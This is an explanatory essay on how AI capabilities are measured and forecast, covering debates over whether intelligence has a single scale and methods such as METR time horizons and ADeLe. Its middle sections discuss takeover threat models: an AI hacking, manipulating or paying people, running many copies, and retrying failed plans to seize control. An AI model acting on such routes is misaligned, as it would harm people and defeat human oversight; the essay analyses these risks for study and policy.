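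Rapid gains on hard programming tasks are some evidence about programming work, but figures from inside AI companies suggest that time horizons are shorter on real work than on test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. By METR's estimate, Opus 4.6 had managed half of METR's 12-hour tasks in February. The models, tasks and ways of judging success all differ, so this isn't a clean comparison.

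The kind of work mattered as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. But OpenAI's own figures also show the agents improving fast. Their success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 13% in March.

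METR has since tried to close part of the gap with a new set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on judgment than on coding. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are closer to researchers' daily work, but they are harder to score consistently because the results depend on the judges' opinions.

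## If intelligence has many dimensions, does the case for catastrophic risk fail?

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large and lasting damage to humanity, and an existential risk is the extreme case in which people die out. The case for catastrophic risk fails only where it depends on placing all minds on one scale. Predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially need such a scale. Other arguments depend only on the claim that an AI system could become good enough at a few dangerous things, which could be true however many dimensions intelligence has.

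### "Smarter than humans"

Kevin Kelly, who helped to found the magazine *Wired*, put the objection plainly in 2017 in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. His main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who fear an AI takeover assume that machines will become smarter than humans.
2. One mind can be smarter than another only if all minds fall on a single line from less to more intelligent.
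3. Intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, so there is no such line.
4. The fear therefore depends on a meaningless idea.

On the third premise, Kelly asks how anyone would rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale by intelligence. Nobody has a measure that does this. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could match, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly compares placing intelligence on a single line to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans on the top rung.

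Kelly has other arguments that don't depend on the second premise. One is that engineers always have to trade one strength against another, so no mind can be best at everything. This looked more plausible in 2017, before general language models overtook many specialised programs. He also asks why the human level shouldn't be close to the maximum, but in chess and Go it plainly wasn't. He is more persuasive when he says that thinking alone doesn't cure diseases, because researchers also need experiments, which take time.

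The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy made a similar criticism in an earlier version of its entry on the ethics of AI. It said that Ray Kurzweil, who expects superintelligent machines to be a blessing, and Nick Bostrom, who fears they will be a disaster, both "seem to assume" that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents are totally ordered. In a total order, any two members either tie or one ranks higher. Whole numbers can be ranked this way, but holiday resorts can't if one has better beaches and the other has better food. The 2026 revision omits this remark from its section on superintelligence.

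The criticism fits only part of what Bostrom wrote. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes a machine that rises from below the human level to match one person, then all of humanity combined, which does sound like measuring intelligence on a single scale. But he also imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455 and points out that we would still have no idea what it could do.

### Two meanings of one word

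Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the argument for risk uses the word "intelligence", however many dimensions intelligence has. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
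3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. The first premise is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal.

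Müller and Cannon imagine a massively improved AlphaGo. People who fear such a program expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They argue that a program that knows only the board can't have these thoughts, so it is harmless. But if the program can think about power switches and bribes, they ask why it would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

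An intelligent machine probably would consider whether its goals are wrong, but having that thought doesn't mean acting on it. A con artist understands that his victims will suffer and cheats them anyway. Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply, and answer that anyone who relies on it has to explain how an agent could have moral insight without any motive to follow it. But a defender of the argument for catastrophic risk needs to claim only that the machine may know what people call wrong, as an atheist knows what a church forbids, without accepting it as a reason to act. People usually revise a goal because it conflicts with something else they care about, and a machine may not care about the same things.

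Reflection would not guarantee our safety either. Müller and Cannon mention, without endorsing, the possibility that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction is the best outcome ethically.

The argument for risk can also work if its second premise is weakened from "any level of intelligence can go with any goal" to "some very capable system could end up with a harmful goal." Müller and Cannon partly concede the weaker premise. They accept that instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly, although they don't count this as a risk from superintelligence.

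### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend Kelly's third premise much more carefully than he did. They argue against what they call the linear model, in which narrow programs rank below people, artificial general intelligence (AGI) ranks at about our level, and superintelligence ranks above it.

They argue that "human level" is a poor mark to put on any scale. It moves, because people stop treating a skill as the height of intellect once a machine has it, as happened with chess. It is also hard to justify, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they lack human skills such as spelling, and could be made the standard instead. A dolphin could just as fairly rate humans lower because we can't communicate by echolocation.

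A bigger problem is that general intelligence may not be one thing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people are predisposed to specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose faculty. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't obviously the same kind of ability as solving verbal puzzles. A measure that leaves out vision ignores a large part of what most people's minds do, but including it requires deciding how much it counts. Any overall figure is therefore partly invented, and it loses more information the less the abilities are correlated.

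They can still call one system more general than another if it can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange". A familiar intelligence resembles ours in what it does or how it works. The term describes a relation to whoever is judging and doesn't rank intelligence. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI doesn't share this history with us, so they expect it to combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within the same field.

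Their main example is the image classifier, a program that identifies what is in a picture. Researchers can make it misidentify a picture by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs making these errors were responding consistently to features of the data that people can't see. An error that looks idiotic may therefore come from a different method of recognising things that usually works well, although critics of AI have taken such errors to show that the programs understand nothing.

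We can learn as little about a system's general ability from one absurd mistake as from one brilliant result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the labels "narrow AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence".

The argument that intelligence has many dimensions is strong for comparisons between people and machines, because their profiles of ability differ so much that no single ranking fits them. It is weaker for comparisons between language models, because a general factor captures much of the difference between them.

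They also predict that people will keep outperforming machines in some respects as long as the two have different architectures, and that a machine better than us at virtually everything is therefore unlikely. This doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions. We can expect different designs to have different strengths, but we can't infer from that how many weaknesses machines will still have or whether those weaknesses will matter. Lorries replaced horses in haulage even though horses are still better on rocky paths.

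### Larger than a human

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated April Fools' Day, parodies arguments like Kelly's by claiming to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a person. It calls "human-level largeness" meaningless because the term could refer to height, weight, volume or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". It also argues that any machine will surely be larger than us on some of these measures and smaller on others. A footnote admits that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

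The joke works because an excavator is larger than a person on any sensible measure. A comparison fails only when the measures disagree, as they do for a python that is longer than a man but lighter. Showing that a quality has many measures, and that nobody has chosen among them, is therefore not enough to rule out a comparison.

The parody can't show that measures of intelligence tend to agree as measures of size do. Things that are much taller than us are usually heavier too. Critics deny that measures of intelligence agree like this, and they are right about today's machines compared with people. The parody shows that Kelly's argument is invalid as it stands, but not whether a better version would succeed.

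Another of the mock proofs is that a machine can never be larger than the same machine and a human together. It parodies the reassuring idea that people who work with AI will always outperform AI alone. The claim about size is true but irrelevant, and the same claim about ability may not even be true, since a weak chess player who overrules a strong program makes the team worse than the program alone.

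Garfinkel and colleagues also explain in a footnote why they set out to prove supersized machines impossible rather than merely far off. Many academics who worry about such machines already accept that none will arrive soon, but think unlikely or distant disasters are worth preparing for, just as people wear seat belts. To answer them, a critic has to show that the danger is nearly impossible, and the fact that intelligence is hard to measure doesn't come close to showing that.

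The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly directly, in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better than Felten at all of them, so they are better centre fielders than he is, and nobody has to decide how much each skill counts. In general, A is ahead of B on any weighting if:

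a₁ ≥ b₁, a₂ ≥ b₂, …, aₙ ≥ bₙ, with at least one of these strictly greater

The a's and b's are the two minds' levels in each of n abilities. Mathematicians call this relation dominance. It gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs of minds but not others. Kelly's second premise is therefore false, because one mind can be smarter than another without all minds falling on a line.

But dominance is a demanding standard. If A and B are equally likely to be ahead on each of ten unrelated abilities, the chance that A is ahead on all ten is 1 in 1,024. We should expect dominance only where abilities rise together or where the gap is enormous, as it is between Felten and a professional. One of his readers added that we know the component skills of a centre fielder but have no agreed list for intelligence. Felten expected machines to overtake people in one ability after another, with no single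 day on which they became smarter.

Daniel Reeves goes further in AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, calling the objection "a quibble". He defines AGI as the point at which we can no longer find anything that AI does worse than people. He concedes that an adult human isn't smarter than a chimpanzee in every way, but argues that this doesn't matter. People have irrigated deserts, eradicated diseases and driven a car on the moon, and chimpanzees survive because people let them.

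This is a better reply than Felten's because it doesn't require dominance. Being ahead in the abilities that give control over the world can be enough. We can't learn from the comparison with chimpanzees whether AI will get that far ahead, or which abilities would get it there.

### Which claims need a single scale?

Warnings about AI usually combine several claims, and these make different demands on measurement:

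| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| AI's intelligence is growing exponentially | one scale for all minds, with a true zero |
| AI will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person | the same |
| AI will reach the human level and pass it | one scale, or superiority in every ability |
| AI will outperform people in virtually every field | a list of fields and a comparison in each |
| AI that programs better will build AI that programs better still | a scale for programming ability |
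| AI could plan, persuade and hack well enough to seize control | a threshold for each ability |
| AI with human-like skills could overpower people by numbers | human-like skill at whatever the attempt requires |

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that an exponential curve of intelligence needs a linear ordering, because otherwise there is nothing to put on the vertical axis. It also needs a true zero, as does any claim about doubling. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad describes the view he rejects as the idea that machines will become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than the average human. That idea needs the same kind of scale, and without one we can't say what would make it true.

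Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in AI's performance, only in the resources going into it. METR's time horizons have since grown exponentially, though they measure the length of tasks rather than intelligence.

The philosopher David Chalmers anticipated part of this problem in a 2010 paper on the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds ours. He restated the argument without using the word "intelligence". His version assumes a capacity, G, where systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. It also assumes that people can build a system with more G than they have, and that some capacity H that we care about rises when G rises enough. G might be programming skill and H some kind of reasoning. If these assumptions hold and nothing gets in the way, both G and H will explode.

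The argument depends on the word "proportionately". If each generation of systems designs a successor that is 10% better, the fiftieth successor is more than 100 times as good as the original. But Chalmers points out that a 10% gain might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%. If the gains keep halving like that, each generation is still better than the last, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, so there is no explosion.

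Chalmers therefore doesn't need a general scale of intelligence, but he still needs a scale for each ability he discusses, so that we can say what 10% more programming ability means. He acknowledges that an argument that succeeds on one measure will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as its logarithm. He answers that the measure has to agree well enough with our intuitive idea of the ability.

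Chalmers's argument also depends on the link between G and H. Test scores for different abilities have risen together so far, which gives his argument some support, but developers were working on all of those abilities at once. A system that concentrated on improving its own programming might become no better at judging people. Thorstad's main objection is that the growth assumptions behind the singularity lack support, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom supplies enough.

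### Thresholds, numbers and hands

A system doesn't have to improve without limit to be dangerous. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six abilities that would help a machine gain control: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. We can test for any of these without ranking it against the others. For example, we don't need to decide how much hacking counts toward intelligence to test whether a system can hack into a well-defended bank.

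We can write the condition for danger in much the same way as Felten's comparison. A system could take a particular route to control if:

aᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every ability i that the route requires

Here aᵢ is the system's level in that ability and tᵢ is the level that the route demands. The formula doesn't add hacking to persuasion or weigh one against the other, and it omits abilities that the route doesn't use. Each threshold depends on the opposition as well as on the machine, so banks can raise the hacking threshold by improving their security.

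Kelly's objection doesn't apply to this version of the case, which some of the people who worry most about AI seem to prefer. Reeves reports the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's observation that Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both avoid the term AGI and talk about the specific capabilities that concern them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also don't use a single score in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Someone driving to the airport predicts that a light is about to change and steers toward the terminal. A superintelligence, in their sense, is much better than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem.

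Their division also helps with the puzzle that Müller and Cannon raise. Two good predictors of the same world should come to agree about what will happen, because both can check their predictions against events. Those checks don't correct where they steer, so a machine could learn everything about human ethics, as a matter of prediction, and still steer elsewhere. But the phrase "almost every problem" again raises the question, asked by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, of how to count problems. That standard is also much higher than the thresholds for one route to control, and whether AI will meet it is an empirical question.

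Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that even machines with only human-like skills would be a "civilization-level problem" if they were trying to disempower us and there were about as many of them as there are people. He thinks such numbers are realistic because training a model takes far more computation than running it. By his estimate, whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year.

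This estimate relies on guesses about how much computation human-level AI will need. The sum is:

copies running for a year = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per copy × 31.5 million seconds)

Cotra's short-horizon anchor puts training at 10³¹ FLOP. If each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, her central figure for a machine equivalent of the brain, that much computation could run about 32 million copies for a year. But if a system with human-like skills took no more training than Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its training computation could run only about 1,600 copies for a year, or 1.6 million if each ran on a thousandth of the computation. So although the argument doesn't need a scale of intelligence, its estimates of the number of copies still depend on a comparison with the brain.

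Karnofsky also assumes that the copies are human-like in every skill that matters, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that AI won't be. A million copies of one model all have the same weaknesses, whereas a million people differ enough that someone can usually do what the rest can't. Large numbers help with work that the copies can divide among themselves, such as searching software for flaws, but they don't supply an ability that the model lacks.

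His argument does answer one form of the objection from embodiment, that software without a body can't hurt anyone. Software can earn or steal money, hire people, deceive them and operate machines remotely. Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog, lists persuading and manipulating people among the dangerous abilities, along with rapid self-copying. People direct factories and armies by sending messages, so software without a body isn't necessarily safe.

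Lacking a body is still a handicap. As long as robots remain clumsy, a hostile system would need people to run power stations and replace broken chips, and it would have to keep paying or deceiving them. If it killed everyone, it would soon lose its electricity. The lack of a body is therefore a stronger reason to doubt quick extinction than to doubt that software could do enormous harm.

### Failing at the weakest step

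An uneven system might be brilliant at most of a plan and hopeless at one part. Easwaran, who had helped Reeves with the argument, apparently wrote a comment under his post calling this their main remaining disagreement. The commenter argues that however skilled AI becomes, it will keep doing some things that look incredibly stupid and are bad for it. It will learn to avoid many of these situations, just as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. But anyone who attempts something really big will run into problems they can't avoid and are very bad at solving.

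A single weakness can make a plan likely to fail. Suppose a plan has four steps that must all succeed, and a system has a 95% chance at each of three steps and a 10% chance at the fourth. Its average over the four steps is 74%, but the plan works less than 9% of the time. This is another reason to distrust an average score, which in this case makes the system look more dangerous than it is.

That protection weakens if the system can try again. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 59%. The system can keep trying only if people miss the earlier failures or do nothing about them, which is less likely for a plan to seize a country than for an attempt to guess a password. The system might also pay a person to do the step it does badly, or choose a plan that avoids that step.

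According to the comment, existential risk from AI remains, but it will look weirder than in the usual story of a machine that smoothly solves every problem. A failed attempt can also be catastrophic, for example if a system releases a dangerous virus and then bungles every later step of its plan.

### Capability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Kelly that intelligence has no single scale, but their argument in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* is about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people became powerful over the past few thousand years by building technology rather than by growing cleverer brains, and that AI is more technology for people to use. A capable system without access to money, networks or machinery has little power, so people can limit the danger by restricting and monitoring that access. This objection would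 be serious even if intelligence did have a single scale.

But some capabilities can be used to gain power that nobody has granted. A good enough hacker can get access that the owner meant to withhold, and a good enough manipulator can persuade someone to hand it over. Companies also have commercial reasons to grant access freely, because an assistant is more useful if it can read the accounts and send payments.

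How much power a system gains from its capability therefore depends on how good it is at these particular things and how good the defences are. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the question is about specific abilities. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions by experiment without first defining intelligence.

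### Waiting for a machine like us

If AI does develop unevenly, people may look for the wrong warning sign. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this point from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who distinguishes two meanings of AGI. A system can be general if it handles many kinds of information and adapts to new situations. What she calls "strict AGI" must behave indistinguishably from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Chatbots are becoming more general, but to qualify as strict AGI they would have to get worse at the many things they already do better than us.

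Schneider warns that people who expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard, because the humanlike stage might never come. She describes current chatbots as "savant systems", far above people in some respects and far below them in others. Such a system could grow more capable for years without ever resembling a person.

The same goes for any rule that requires a government to act once AI reaches human level. If human level means matching people at everything, the rule won't cover a system that can break into almost any computer but miscounts the chairs in a photograph.

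## How can capabilities be forecast more reliably?

Lawmakers who don't want to wait for "human level" AI need forecasts of particular abilities. These forecasts will be uncertain, but forecasters can state them so that other people can check them, and can show how much each forecast depends on its assumptions.

### Predictions that someone can settle

The simplest improvement is to predict a definite result. The forecaster names a task, the conditions and a deadline, gives a probability, and says in advance how to decide whether the result happened.

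In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Because the question was precise, the result exposed both groups' error. Someone who had only predicted that AI would become "good at mathematics" could have claimed success whatever happened.

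A forecasting question should specify the test conditions as carefully as the task, including the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. Suppose someone had asked in August 2026 whether any model would score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter would make the answer yes, but its 62.7% with the standard harness would leave the question open. Specifying the conditions makes a system's surroundings part of the forecast. A question about a robot, for example, can specify an unfamiliar kitchen.

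Forecasters mostly ask about things that are easy to score. In December 2024, a forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence answered a survey on what AI would be like at the end of 2025. The survey had five questions on benchmarks, four on the risk categories that OpenAI uses, one on revenue and one on public attention to AI, but none on physical work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track the view that automating AI research will lead to a surge in capabilities, which explains the choice of questions.

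Her predictions for benchmark scores were somewhat too high, and her prediction for revenue was much too low. Forecasts of benchmark scores and of commercial value are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a longer record. It made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. But the rate doesn't show whether the forecasting is good, because predicting only safe things could raise it. If the predictions had included probabilities, we could check whether events rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The report also grades its own predictions, though it publishes its reasons.

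### Matching a model's abilities to a task

Asking whether a model can do one task doesn't help much in predicting whether it can do the next, and a company may want to use a model for thousands of tasks that nobody has tried it on. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) address this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating tasks and models on the same 18 scales. They call the method ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

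Eleven of the scales describe general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a written description and three sample questions for every level. For example, a child taking the Sally-Anne test has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, although Anne has since moved it. The test might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

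GPT-4o, a language model, applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. It also rated how hard each answer is to guess, so a question with four options gets 75%. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and then resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average.

Zhou and colleagues then work out a model's ability on each scale from its results. For knowledge of natural science, they use only the questions where no other demand is higher than the demand for that knowledge. They fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand, and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 on this scale, so it should get about half of the questions at level 4.3 right and more of the easier ones.

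The model answered 62% of the questions in that group correctly. If a tester included the hardest questions 500 times, this percentage would fall below 40%, but the estimate of 4.3 would stay the same. The estimate also doesn't depend on how other models performed, unlike a value on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Comparing averages would wrongly predict success, because the model's average ability (2.25) is well above the task's average demand (1.25).

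For their actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each of 15 language models. It learns from the ratings which kinds of question that model gets wrong. They score its predictions with a measure called AUROC. If we pick one question the model got right and one it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the program considered success more likely on the first. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They compared the program with a Llama model that they had trained to predict success directly from the text of the question:

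| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Llama reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings have no advantage on familiar tasks, but they predict better on unfamiliar ones, where a forecast is most useful. The program's probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by only about four percentage points on average even on new benchmarks.

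The drop on new benchmarks was larger for models that reason at length before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the collection has too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail. This shortage matters more now than in early 2025 because leading models have become much stronger.

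Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure may be the AUROC rather than the percentage of correct predictions, since the paper gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks. GPT-4o got 71% of all the questions right, so always predicting success for it would be right 71% of the time without any ratings.

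Zhou and colleagues say their ability scores lie on a ratio scale, so a score of 4 would mean twice the ability of a score of 2. That is a strong claim for levels that people defined in words, but the predictions don't depend on it. The statistical program only checks whether each rating is above or below some cut-off, so it would work equally well if the steps between levels were unequal.

The ADeLe Team argues that time horizons predict less because they use only one dimension, which resembles ADeLe's scale for how long a task takes. Adding scales helps up to a point, since Zhou and colleagues found that six predicted almost as well as the full set. They chose their scales in advance, while the researchers who added four axes to Epoch's index extracted them from the scores.

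The ratings also show what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team compared what the creators of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with what the questions require, and gave nine of the benchmarks a validity of 0%. A set of civil service exam questions, for instance, is supposed to test logical reasoning but also requires several kinds of knowledge.

ADeLe predicts how an existing model will do on a new task. Forecasting next year's models would require extrapolating each ability separately, which adds the usual uncertainty of extrapolation. The published scales cover only text and leave out navigation and robotics. Few of the questions require a model to act and then respond to what happens. A model's ability profile would probably also change with its harness, so it describes the model together with its tools. Microsoft says researchers could extend the method to systems with bodies, but they would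 first need scales for demands such as touch and grip.

### Extrapolating a time horizon

Forecasting future systems usually means extending a trend. The result depends on which trend the forecaster chooses, and a single answer hides this.

Suppose we start from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every d days, then after t days it will be:

horizon = 12 hours × 2^(t ÷ d)

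METR's January 2026 analysis gave three values for d, depending on how far back the data went. A year after Opus 4.6, they lead to very different horizons:

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 210 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 83 hours |
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 43 hours |

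A task of 43 hours takes about one working week, and one of 210 hours takes more than five. A company deciding whether to hire programmers next year might act differently in the two cases.

In a one-year forecast, the starting point adds even more uncertainty than the trend. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the top is about 12 times the bottom, while the fastest trend gives a result only about five times the slowest after a year. Better measurement of today's models would therefore narrow the forecast more than agreement about the trend would. The difference between the trends keeps growing, however, and becomes the larger source of uncertainty after about 19 months.

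The low end of the interval combined with the slowest trend gives 19 hours, and the high end with the fastest trend gives more than 1,100. All of these figures are above the 16-hour limit of METR's older tasks, so nobody could use those tasks to tell which forecast was right. A horizon measured on METR's newer, longer tasks may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

A forecast for later years should also allow for changes in the growth rate. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and covers AI risk, points out in its account of why AI forecasts changed during 2025 that AI companies have grown by taking chips, electricity and staff from other uses. At current rates, AI would use a huge share of all three by 2032, leaving little more to take. Someone who extends today's doubling time to 2035 is assuming that these limits won't slow growth.

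Even a perfect extrapolation would apply only to the kind of task METR uses. A horizon of 210 hours wouldn't be enough to predict whether a robot could spend five weeks renovating a house, or how a model would cope with colleagues who change their minds.

### Three estimates of the same date

Forecasters can guard against the faults of one measure by using several. The AI Futures Project does this to forecast the arrival of Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Companies don't have to make that choice, so people may disagree about when the milestone has arrived.

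The AI Futures Project's model depends on an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The project originally based this estimate on time horizons alone, but that meant deciding how long a task an AI must be able to complete to qualify, and the project isn't sure any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. In August 2026, the project therefore added two more ways to estimate the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and the other on how much revenue the leading company earns.

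A simple version of the speed-up method needs three numbers. Let u be the current speed-up, where 1 means that AI makes no difference, and let U be the speed-up at which an Automated Coder exists. If the gain above 1 doubles every d months, the remaining time is:

months = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the model, takes 2 as the current speed-up, 20 as the requirement and 5 months as the doubling time. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter:

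| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Requirement of 32 instead of 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 5 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current speed-up of 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current speed-up of 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 | April 2030 |

The requirement hardly affects the forecast date, although it sounds like the most speculative number. The current speed-up matters much more, and people could in principle measure it today. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. That figure comes from a METR study that found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

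The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates of the speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The surveys aren't fully comparable, because the earlier figure is a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a different kind of average. The project also suspects that employees overestimate the speed-up. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys suggest, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

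In the revenue method, the project estimates how a company's revenue rises with its models' capability. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters then guess how much the leading company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to measure than a speed-up, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

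All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the methods share a model and its assumptions about the growth of effective compute, and the same person chose the numbers for all three. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed. One of them, Eli Lifland, had seen results from the simple speed-up method before he chose his numbers for it.

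A reader raised the more basic objection that AI might still be unable to work without a programmer, however much it speeds one up. This kind of bottleneck held back software releases. The full model is meant to account for it by estimating the share of programming tasks AI can do, but the forecasters assume that share will eventually reach 100%.

Each forecaster gives the three methods different weights, and the model combines the results into a probability for every date. The forecasters then adjust for what the model might have missed. For Brendan Halstead, the third member of the team, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown errors. The forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed it down wouldn't prove them wrong.

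That allowance for errors is sensible, because varying the inputs can't reveal a fault in the model's structure. According to 80,000 Hours, the model's first version left out the fact that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Correcting this made the forecast date one to two years later.

### Grading a scenario

In April 2025, the same group published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. It included numerical predictions so people could grade it later. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had AI solving 85% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but models took longer to reach that score.

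The 65% is a single measure and depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute and would otherwise have dominated the average. Without that step, the average pace was 75% and the median 84%. In August, the project's estimate was 70% to 90%.

The lowest grade was 17%, for the speed-up of programmers. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that the grade was low mostly because the AI Futures Project had changed its mind about the starting level. METR's study, which came out after the scenario, led the project to lower its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so progress since the scenario looked close to zero, even though the project believed that the speed-up had grown considerably.

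Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. Some of the events it described haven't happened, such as the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together in mid-2026.

The project also uses the grade to correct its forecast. The scenario reached an Automated Coder at about the start of 2027, or 1.75 years after publication. If the real pace is p times the predicted one, the new date is:

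date = 2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ p

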